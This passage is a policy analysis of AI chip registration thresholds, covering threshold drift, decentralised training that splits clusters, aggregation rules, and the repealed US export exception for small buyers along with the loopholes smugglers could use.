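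The census argument is about counting chips, but a low threshold mostly adds holders. Whether the burden stays small depends on what each holder has to do. BIS estimated that its proposed survey would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. That survey also covered models, security and safety tests, so a list of chips would take far less time. If 10,000 small sites each spent four hours a year on a form, the total would be 40,000 hours, eight times the BIS estimate, but the burden on any one laboratory would be small.

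The duties in existing proposals are much heavier than a yearly form. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a company above the threshold would have to notify BIS every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. If it dropped below the threshold, it would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires governments to update their registers at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before any registered AI chips move. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. A cloud company could hire people to handle this work, but in a small laboratory it would probably fall to whoever looks after the server.

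Privacy is the more awkward objection, because it applies to the benefit that Aarne and Petrie describe. They want small holders on the register partly so that governments can extend oversight to them later. An owner could reasonably reply that this means agreeing to duties nobody has yet defined. A register of sites with 16 H100s would also be a security risk, because it would list places that each hold half a million dollars' worth of equipment, many of them without guards. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act.

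A low threshold seems defensible if the form is short and the law specifies what officials may do with it and requires new legislation before small holders can be given new duties. It is much harder to defend if registration brings the full set of duties.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards altogether. They think a company or government buying enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention, and that recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a registry that did count them could not set its threshold very low without intruding on consumer hardware.

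### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed speed threshold that exempted two standard servers in 2023 no longer exempts even one with newer chips. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight B200 chips, the successors to the H100, is as fast as about 18 H100s. Epoch AI rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s, so eight of those also exceed the limit.

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.38 a year. The chips in the leading supercomputers improved faster, by a factor of 1.6 a year. If these rates continue, a single chip will be as fast as 16 H100s roughly between 2028 and 2031, six to nine years after the H100's release.

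A high threshold also becomes less selective as data centres grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the largest data centre of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and forecasts 1.4 million for the largest of 2026. A threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would have covered only the very biggest clusters when BIS proposed it. On that forecast, by 2026 it would be between a fourteenth and a twenty-eighth of the largest data centre's capacity.

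Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they make the same hardware more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They judged the safety of their training limits assuming algorithms from mid-2025. If the trend holds, 16 H100s could do a year and a half later what about 80 could do at that time. To keep the abilities of exempt users constant, a threshold of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. The registry would then cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong, so their treaty also restricts research.

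Aarne and Petrie argue that the threshold does not have to fall as algorithms improve, because the same advances also help developers with much more hardware. Those developers, they argue, will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against the weaker ones, so it would be enough to govern the frontier as it moves. On this view, the threshold could rise over time. If it kept pace with the leading supercomputers, whose performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, a threshold of 16 would rise to 250 in three years.

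After three years, one argument leads to a threshold below one H100 and the other to a threshold of 250. They differ on whether a given level of ability stays dangerous once others have better models. For military advantage, Aarne and Petrie seem right that it doesn't, because the advantage depends on the gap between rivals. Help with making a biological weapon is a harder case. Scher and colleagues think that some of these attacks will remain cheap to carry out and extremely difficult to defend against, even for those with better models. If they are right, the threshold can't rise safely, and lowering it wouldn't solve the problem either.

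### Who may change the number

Because of this drift, the power to revise the threshold matters almost as much as its starting value. Executive Order 14110 gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce. In the Federal Register, BIS expected more companies to reach the thresholds as the technology spread, but suggested that updating the thresholds might limit the increase, which implies raising them as hardware improves.

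The European Union's AI Act, which has a training threshold but no hardware threshold, also allows the threshold to be updated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically, although the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. A formula would spare officials a political fight at each revision, but its designers would first have to decide whether to raise the threshold as hardware improves or lower it as algorithms become more efficient.

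The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues divides the power to change its limits between a technical body and an executive council. The technical body tests models from approved training runs to see whether the limits still make sense, and proposes changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change the hardware threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs the approval of the council, which initially consists of the United States and China, either of which can veto it. The treaty also provides for a review conference every three years.

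The paper presents the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to loosen the rules, but it also lets one government block tightening. If the director-general cut the limit from 16 to eight after a breakthrough, one government could restore the old limit a month later. The paper cites an estimate that one such breakthrough, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An emergency reduction could instead stand until both governments agreed to reverse it. A government might then be less willing to sign, since it would be giving an official the power to bind it indefinitely.

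### Introducing the threshold in stages

A registry can reach its final threshold in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with the largest clusters and working down. The table shows their deadline for each cluster size and how long a cluster of that size would need for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
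| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Except at the very top, each deadline falls at about the time a banned run started on the first day would finish, or slightly before, so the timetable in effect applies the time formula again. It also lets officials start with the sites that are easiest to find while they build up the staff to look for the others.

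As the paper acknowledges, staging gives owners who know their turn is coming time to hide chips. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's own text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. For clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, two years is probably more realistic than 120 days.

Duties, like deadlines, can vary with size. The draft treaty's rules are stricter for small holders. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, while those below 1,000 have to move into shared facilities that their owners use remotely. That makes sense for a treaty with a limited number of inspectors, but a domestic registry could do the reverse. Owners of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents might send in a short form once a year, and those above 1,000 might report every quarter. Inspections and advance notice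 of large training runs could begin at 10,000. An error in the lowest threshold would then matter less, because owners who crossed it would only have to file the short annual form.

### Running models and small experiments

All these derivations start from training, but people can also do harm by running a model that someone else has trained. The total FLOP of a training run is the wrong starting point for a threshold meant to prevent that harm. Scher and colleagues say their framework focuses on preventing the creation of dangerous models. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart also expect that future agreements may need to cover running models and post-training.

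An exempt user with 16 H100s could run roughly 300 copies of a language model at once, each writing 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. This estimate assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, that each token takes about two operations per parameter in use, and that the chips reach 10 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, which gives a total of about 16,000 tokens per second. If a regulator worried about 10,000 copies working together, say on cyberattacks, the matching limit would be about 500 H100s. A regulator could derive a threshold for running models this way, but the result changes with every assumption about the model, and any such threshold would be meaningless if a single copy were dangerous.

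Research experiments fit even less well. An exempt user with 16 H100s could run an experiment of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, which allows 50 of that size in a year, or thousands of smaller ones. Some discoveries need very little computation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, estimates that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers must have used more than that in earlier attempts, but 16 H100s could repeat the final run in 24 minutes, and a single H100 in under seven hours.

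## Splitting one cluster into parts below the threshold

A registration threshold applies to each set of chips separately, so an owner could try to avoid it by dividing a large cluster into several small ones. A few years ago, splitting a cluster this way would have made a large training run impractically slow. Newer methods let distant sites train the same model over ordinary internet connections, although the public runs that use them are still far smaller than the leading ones. How much splitting weakens a registry depends on how many parts an owner would need to stay below the threshold, and on whether the law counts those parts together.

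### Why large runs have needed one site

Developers train a model by feeding it a batch of text, calculating a small correction to its parameters, applying the correction and moving on to the next batch. In a large run, thousands of chips share each batch and have to combine their corrections before any of them can continue. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

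Chips need very fast links to work as one cluster. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and between servers in a data centre at tens. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits (tens of megabytes) per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). Exchanging the corrections for a single batch would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Training takes about 235,000 batches, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

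Breakdowns are another reason to keep the chips together. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s and, according to Avraham and colleagues, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. When chips work in lockstep, one failure can stop them all. A company that owns the whole cluster can keep spare machines ready and restart training from a saved copy. This is much harder when the machines belong to strangers and may disappear without warning.

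### What low-communication training changes

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps.
3. The sites exchange the total change in their parameters, and the system averages these changes to update the shared model.
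4. Every site continues from the updated model.

If the sites work alone for 500 steps at a time, they send about a five-hundredth as much data. Epoch AI reports that this reduced the model's performance only slightly. Later versions of this method also compress the changes or send them in the background while training continues.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that removes most of the waiting. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and carries on without the others. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training on models of up to nine billion parameters and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also worked with two different types of Google chip in the same run. The experiments used Google's own hardware and fairly small models, but they weaken the old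 assumption that a training run needs identical chips in one building.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the chips and no central body is in charge. OpenAI and Google have already trained leading models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across several data centres.

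Distributed training by companies of this size hardly threatens a registry, because each of their sites is very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The fibre would add less than 1 per cent to construction costs, and the run would take at most 5 per cent longer. The smallest site would hold about 1,530 GB200 racks, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and would have to register under any threshold published so far. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses, which are simpler to operate, until they run short of power.

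### How large the public runs have been

The concern for a registry is that someone could train a large model across many small holdings. A few startups have trained models this way openly, partly to show that it is possible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By this rule, Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure for Consilience in the table uses the same rule.

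| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Who could contribute chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | about 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. At most 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes, exchanged compressed updates for about 70 seconds, and then repeated the cycle. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6 per cent.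 INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and Consilience 24.2 per cent.

Covenant-72B shows that the method works at a useful scale, but every participant would have had to register individually under the strictest published standard, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200 chips, which exceeds it. Pluralis-8B is a better example of a run on tiny holdings, since its volunteers mostly used single consumer graphics cards, but it took only a fifteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

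Both are far smaller than frontier training runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. If leading runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 5,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B did.

Training over the internet has been growing faster, by about 20 times a year. At those rates it would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will reach the frontier this decade. The technical obstacles look surmountable, but Epoch AI expects volunteer projects to struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins at a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That estimate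 is probably too high, because it assumes that the network would run at its peak speed throughout, and Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is very different from training.

The forecast offers a registry limited reassurance, because a run can be far behind the frontier and still exceed a fixed limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 20 times the draft treaty's ban threshold. Epoch AI's doubts also concern projects that have to recruit strangers, whereas a rich company or a government that wanted to split a cluster could buy the chips itself.

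Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run to avoid oversight. They think new low-communication training methods make this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They note that these methods don't reduce the number of chips a run needs. Export controls on chips therefore remain effective, and a registration threshold still determines how many separate holdings someone would need.

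### How the threshold fixes the number of parts

The minimum follows from a simple division, rounded up:

number of parts = H100-equivalents needed for the run ÷ registration threshold

The time formula shows that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s for a year, since each H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations a year with 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. The table shows the result for three thresholds, assuming that splitting causes no loss of efficiency. The middle threshold, 758 H100-equivalents, is 12 million TPP.

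| Training run | H100s needed for one year | Parts of 16 | Parts of 758 | Parts of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 200 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about the size of Grok 4) | 16,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 1 |

Where the table shows a 1, the owner doesn't need to split the cluster, because a single exempt holding could finish the run within the year. This is true of every run in the table at a threshold of 50,000 chips. Finishing a run faster takes more holdings. For example, finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months would take either 800 holdings of 16 chips each or 17 holdings of 758 chips each.

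With a low threshold, someone splitting a cluster needs many more premises, electricity contracts and internet connections, and has to involve many more people who might talk. The chips themselves don't become more expensive. At 2025 prices, 3,200 H100s would cost about $100 million whether they were in one building or split into 200 holdings of 16.

Inefficiency raises the number of holdings needed. Some of the loss is time spent waiting. Covenant-72B's participants spent about 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and at that rate 200 holdings would become 212. Pluralis-8B, with its slower and less reliable machines, processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a data-centre run, which would raise 200 to nearly 320.

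When sites train alone, their models also diverge, and averaging them gives a worse model than training one together. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs 1.5 times as much computation to get the same result. Extending that trend, it suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. On the same trend, 200 sites would need about 2.8 times as much, but the extra sites needed to supply it bring losses of their own. The developer would end up needing about 720 sites and 3.6 times the computation. For holdings of 758 H100-equivalents, the minimum number of sites rises only from five to six. A low threshold therefore makes splitting a cluster harder than simple division suggests.

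These figures are rough. Epoch AI's penalty may be too high for the newest methods, since Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss of quality with eight groups of chips. It may also be too low for hundreds of sites, where any figure is an extrapolation because Covenant-72B combined at most 20 participants at a time. Small holdings may also have too little memory for a large model. A regulator should treat 200 as a minimum and shouldn't count on the true number being much higher. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* found through modelling that hardware kept below proposed registration thresholds could still reach regulated training scales, at extra cost.

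Splitting a cluster into more parts gives officials more chances to discover one. Suppose officials have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding any given site. They would then have a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one of five sites, but an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of 200. This assumes that the discoveries are independent, which they wouldn't be if all the sites relied on the same disguise. More importantly, officials who found a site with 16 H100s would see an exempt user who had apparently broken no rule. The discovery would only help if the law treated the site as part of a larger cluster.

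### Adding chips together by place, network and use

Scher and colleagues try to do this in their definition of a "covered chip cluster". It adds chips together if any one of these is true:

- The chips are physically in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The treaty's limits on speed and memory then apply to the total. The definition doesn't mention owners, so it can combine chips that belong to different people. (Aggregation by ownership is a separate rule, which matters most when someone buys through several companies.)

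Location is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can count the servers in a room. It also applies before anyone has done anything wrong. But the draft doesn't specify how close together chips must be, and a national law would have to define "the same place" as a room, a building or a campus. Under any of these definitions, a run spread across distant towns would not be covered.

The network rule is meant to cover chips in separate places that are connected by fast links. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so the rule would not affect ordinary people. But low-communication training works over those slower connections. Lidin and colleagues assumed that each participant could download at 500 megabits per second and upload at 110. Even if a regulator added up both directions for all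 20 participants, the total would be 12.2 gigabits per second, less than half the limit.

Whether Pluralis-8B exceeds the limit depends on whether the rule counts the capacity of its connections or the traffic on them. Avraham and colleagues report about 61 volunteer machines at a time, with a median download speed of 703 megabits per second. Together their connections could carry roughly 43 gigabits per second, which is over the limit. But the designers estimated that each machine would need only 113 to 186 megabits per second, or 7 to 11 gigabits per second in total. Capacity is easier to check than traffic and harder to manipulate.

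Lowering the limit wouldn't solve the problem. At 100 megabits per second, the rule would treat a large share of the world's home computers as linked, even if they had never exchanged data. No speed limit can distinguish the computers that trained Covenant-72B from those of unrelated people with good internet connections, because the two groups differ in how they use their connections.

Only the rule on joint work makes that distinction. It has no minimum speed, so it covers both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. But joint work is much harder to see than a server or a cable, and it can begin or end in an afternoon. Kryś and colleagues think officials might detect it from how much data sites exchange and which internet addresses they contact, but that this would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information with one another. The term "workloads" is also very broad. It would include Folding@home,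 which had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and trained no AI models. A registry could limit the rule to joint work that trains or runs AI models and lasts more than a few days.

The chips' location and network connections are therefore better criteria for deciding in advance who has to register. Joint work on a run is better handled through a duty on whoever organises the run, and through penalties if officials later discover that several exempt holdings were really one cluster.

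### Bans on dividing and rotating chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also addresses splitting. It lets exempt chips stay outside monitored facilities only if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. When the treaty takes effect, governments must not break up or reassign existing clusters to get them below the limit. Without the ban on rotation, a registry that took a snapshot every 90 days could miss a cluster that existed only between reports.

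These clauses bind governments, so a national law would have to turn them into duties for owners. It would also have to account for an owner's motive. A laboratory with 17 H100s might sell one because it needs the money or because it wants to leave the registry, and the sale looks the same either way. Proving the motive would be slow and hardly worth the effort for one chip.

A mechanical rule could avoid most of these arguments by counting the most chips an owner had held or used together at any time in the past year, rather than the number on the reporting date. BIS proposed something similar when it asked companies that fell below its threshold to keep confirming this for seven more quarters. An honest laboratory that sold a chip would file one more short form. An owner who divided 3,200 H100s among 200 sites would stay on the register for a year and have to say where the chips had gone.

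Neither approach helps with someone who buys chips in small lots from the start and never assembles a large cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people could build an unmonitored cluster from "loose" chips. They would not register every such chip, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters, and they rely partly on whistleblowers to report new clusters. That expectation is reasonable under a treaty that also tracks all new production, but much less so for a national registry when companies sell AI chips freely.

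### Three difficult cases

The aggregation rules produce different results for holdings that look similar in size. The table shows the results for three firms that each keep a server with eight H100s in the same building, a university where ten laboratories each own four H100s, and the Pluralis-8B volunteer network.

| Case | Same place | Links above 25 gigabits per second | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
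| Three firms in one building | Yes | Depends on the building's network | No |
| University laboratories | Depends on the definition | Probably | Only if they pool their chips |
| Pluralis-8B | No | Depends on whether capacity or traffic counts | Yes |

The draft treaty covers the first case, listing three such servers in one building (24 H100s in total) as an example of a covered cluster. This seems harsh on the firms, which may have no connection to each other. A firm could become subject to the rules because a new tenant moved into the building, and might not know it. But if the law counted each owner's chips separately, someone could put 200 servers in one building under the names of 200 firms and stay exempt.

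The law could require whoever runs a building to register the chips in it. A data-centre operator already knows which tenants have servers there and how much power they use, so it could file one entry that lists them all. The tenants would only have to tell the operator what they had installed. This works less well in an ordinary office block, where the landlord may not know what an AI chip is. There, the law might count different firms' chips together only if they share a network or if the total is well above the threshold.

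The university has 40 H100s, and no laboratory has more than four. If the laboratories are in separate buildings, the definition of "place" may not combine them, but the links between servers on a modern campus network can easily total more than 25 gigabits per second. The rule would then treat the university as one cluster even if the laboratories had never worked together. This is probably the right result, because 40 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months, and the laboratories could pool their chips without buying anything or moving a server.

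The burden should fall on the university's computing office rather than on each laboratory. Filling in a registry's short annual form would be a minor task. Under the draft treaty, the university would probably have to move its chips to a shared facility, which is a much bigger demand on laboratories whose work has nothing to do with large models.

Pluralis-8B is the hardest case. The volunteers' machines were in many places and changed constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Yet the run had about 40 H100-equivalents, according to Avraham and colleagues, and the volunteers' graphics cards alone had more than twice the draft treaty's memory limit. At 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, the run would also have needed the treaty body's approval. But it would make little sense to register someone with one gaming card because strangers had joined the same project.

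The organiser is a more sensible choice. Pluralis, the company behind the run, checked each machine before admitting it and kept a database of contributors' accounts, machines and recent activity. It could have filed a registry entry from these records. It also supplied a large part of the hardware. Twenty-four of its own machines had the computing power of about 12 H100s, and it ran 20 more machines. If those were as fast as the first 24, Pluralis had about 22 H100-equivalents and would have been over the limit even without the volunteers' machines.

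Other networks may have no such organiser. Covenant-72B used a blockchain to coordinate its participants, and Lidin and colleagues could count only the participants' blockchain identifiers, which can change hands. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, but that full decentralisation was a stated goal. A fully decentralised network would have nobody to register it and nobody a government could order to stop it. The law would then have to put the duty to register on participants, perhaps on those who contribute more than one H100-equivalent. That rule would have covered everyone who met the hardware requirement for Covenant-72B, but few of the volunteers in Pluralis-8B.

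## Buying small quantities through many companies

A buyer can also stay below a threshold by splitting the chips among several companies. If ten companies in ten towns each own 16 H100s, each looks like a small user, even if one person controls them all. The closest precedent for a rule against this is the exemption for small buyers in the AI Diffusion Rule, the US export rule of January 2025. The exemption was based on the total computing power a buyer received, and it counted companies in the same group together. BIS never enforced the rule and has since repealed most of it, but the text is still a useful guide to what such an exemption has to specify.

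### The Low Processing Performance exception

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let smaller orders go ahead without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year. That is 1,699 H100s, usually rounded to 1,700, or nine GB200 racks. The limit applied to all sellers together, so a company that had received 1,000 H100s from one exporter could get only 699 more from others that year. The number of shipments was not limited.

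Buyers in most of the world qualified for the exception, but it excluded Macau, countries under a US arms embargo (including China), and any company headquartered in one of those places or with its ultimate parent there. Exporters had to sell directly to the recipient rather than through distributors, and BIS also ruled out transfers within the recipient's country.

The paperwork went like this:

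1. Before shipping, the exporter got a signed statement from the buyer. The buyer certified that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP that year, and agreed not to pass the chips to prohibited users.
2. If a shipment exceeded 3.2 million TPP, or about 202 H100s, the exporter notified BIS in advance.
3. Within 30 days of any shipment, the exporter sent BIS a copy of the buyer's statement.
4. A buyer that reached the yearly limit told BIS.

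BIS could not have worked out a buyer's total from these papers. The signed statement gave the type of chip but not the quantity, and only the larger shipments needed a separate notice. A buyer could have ordered 200 H100s from each of ten exporters, 2,000 in all, and BIS would have received ten statements with no quantities. Each exporter knew only its own sales and had to take the buyer's word for what it bought elsewhere.

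The wording of the statement had a gap too. A buyer that already had 1,600 H100s had not yet reached the limit, so it could truthfully sign the statement and then order 500 more. BIS's explanation of the rule described a statement that would also cover the new order, but the model text left this out. The extra chips would still have exceeded the limit, but without a false signature it would have been harder to show that the buyer did so intentionally. A registry could avoid both problems by asking for the quantity in every sale and the buyer's total after it.

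LPP defined the recipient as the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips, so a group with ten subsidiaries shared one limit. Buyers from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could instead count chips against the limit of a different company that would operate them. On that wording, an owner with ten operators could have held ten times the limit.

The limit also applied to the chips a company bought each year, whereas a registration threshold applies to the chips it holds. A company could have received 1,699 H100s every year and owned 8,495 after five years without needing a licence. A regulator who copied LPP into a registry would have to replace the yearly limit with a running total.

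### The criticism that companies are cheap

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, criticised LPP in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Burga pointed out that smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. Each company could then buy about 1,700 H100s a year, worth $42.5 million, and LPP did not limit the total for a country. Burga expected LPP to become the weakest part of the export controls.

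The lack of a country limit was a large gap. The Diffusion Rule capped licensed chips for most countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Ten companies in one of those countries that each took the LPP maximum every year from 2025 to 2027 would together have received more than that.

Setting up new companies would not have lawfully increased anyone's allowance, because LPP counted them all under their ultimate parent. A smuggler would have had to hide the common owner, for example by putting each company in a different person's name. This would have been easy, since buyers didn't have to name the company's owner in their statement. Burga's criticism is therefore strongest as a point about checking, because the counting rule was sound but BIS would have had little means of applying it.

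Burga proposed lowering the limit to 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, for less trusted destinations. These were two groups of countries that the US already restricted over national security and missile technology, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers there could still get 1,700 H100s if the chips had certified security features, such as a way to check their location.

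The table shows how many companies someone would need to gather 100,000 H100s. It uses the price of $25,000 a chip implied by Burga's figures and assumes that each company costs $3,000 to set up. The last row uses the threshold from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Limit per company | Companies needed | Value of each company's chips | Cost of setting up the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
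| 1,700 | 59 | $42.5 million | $177,000 |
| 200 | 500 | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| 16 | 6,250 | $400,000 | about $19 million |

The chips would cost $2.5 billion, so buying them through even 6,250 companies would add less than 1 per cent to the bill. As with a split cluster, the deterrent is the number of people and places involved, since each company needs a director, a bank account and a delivery address.

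Lower limits also make each order look less suspicious. A new company with no customers that orders $42.5 million of chips ought to worry any seller, but one that orders $400,000 looks like a startup. Splitting a purchase into smaller orders leaves more traces, but a low limit helps officials only if they can compare orders from different sellers and notice, for example, that 40 buyers share an address. If they look at each order separately, they may be better off with fewer, larger orders.

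Waiting helps a smuggler get around a limit on yearly purchases, but not a limit on holdings. Over two years, a smuggler could gather 100,000 H100s through 30 companies if each could buy 1,700 a year, or through 250 companies if each could buy 200 a year. If companies could hold up to 16 H100s without registering, the smuggler would need 6,250 companies, however long it waited.

### How smugglers have bought chips

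BIS's Diffusion Rule cites credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where the controls did not apply. Counting purchases by ultimate parent works well against openly declared subsidiaries, but much less well against front companies whose papers show no connection to the real buyer.

US criminal cases include both small and large lots. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over exports to China through a Florida company named like an estate agency. According to the indictment, the company had never dealt in property, and it sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments. Together, those chips were about as fast as 126 H100s, so all of them would have fitted under Burga's lower limit. A limit of 16 H100s would have caught them unless the group had split them among at least eight companies.

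In a much larger case, announced the following month, a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which would be several thousand chips. Prosecutors said that those involved had falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their destination. A size limit does little to stop this method, because someone willing to mislabel a shipment of GPUs doesn't need to keep the order small.

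These cases can't show how common small lots are, because they include only smugglers who got caught. Small orders through many companies may be rare or just harder to detect. The CNAS estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 is too uncertain to settle this. If it is right and the chips were as fast as H100s, smugglers would have needed 83 companies to stay within a yearly limit of 1,700 chips each, or 700 companies with a limit of 200. Buying through 83 companies seems easy for organised smugglers. Using 700 would be a serious undertaking, but possible for a trade worth billions of dollars.

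### What a lower limit costs honest buyers

A limit of 200 H100-equivalents would let a company buy one GB200 rack a year. Few hospitals or university laboratories would want more. A regional cloud company or a national research centre might easily want a second rack, for which it would need either a licence or chips with the certified security features.

Under the Diffusion Rule, an exporter applying for a licence would have had to attach a purchase order or firm contract for the actual number of chips, although the contract could depend on approval. Licences would generally have lasted a year, so a company that built its data centre in stages might have had to apply several times. Most countries were also subject to the overall cap on licensed chips, so a good application could have failed because other buyers had used up the allowance.

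Burga's rebuilding.tech proposal reduces this burden by applying the lower limit only in some countries and giving buyers there a way to keep the higher one. But those buyers would depend on manufacturers to build the required security features and get them certified. A cloud company in Manila would be subject to the lower limit until Nvidia acted, and could do nothing to speed this up. Burga recognised part of this problem and suggested delaying the change to give manufacturers time.

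An alternative is to limit the total that all small buyers in a country can receive. This would work even if officials never found out who owned the companies. However, a smuggler with 30 companies could use up the country's allowance in January, leaving nothing for an honest startup that ordered in June.

A registry can set a lower limit than an export rule as long as registration stays easy, because exceeding the limit then has milder consequences. A laboratory with its 17th H100 would have to fill in a form, whereas a foreign company that ordered its 203rd under Burga's plan might have to wait months for a decision.

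### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026), BIS chose not to enforce the rule but left it in the regulations. As a result, there is no record of how LPP would have worked in practice, including how many companies would have used it and how many false statements BIS would have caught.

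BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that the White House announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 March. A draft global rule reported that month would have given orders below 1,000 chips only a light review, but it is unclear whether this was the text BIS withdrew. A 1,000-chip limit would have been looser than LPP for the newest hardware, because 1,000 GB200 processors are as fast as about 2,500 H100s.

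The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the formal repeal in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule and several licence exceptions but kept an exception for chip manufacturing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). LPP was one of the exceptions removed, according to Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

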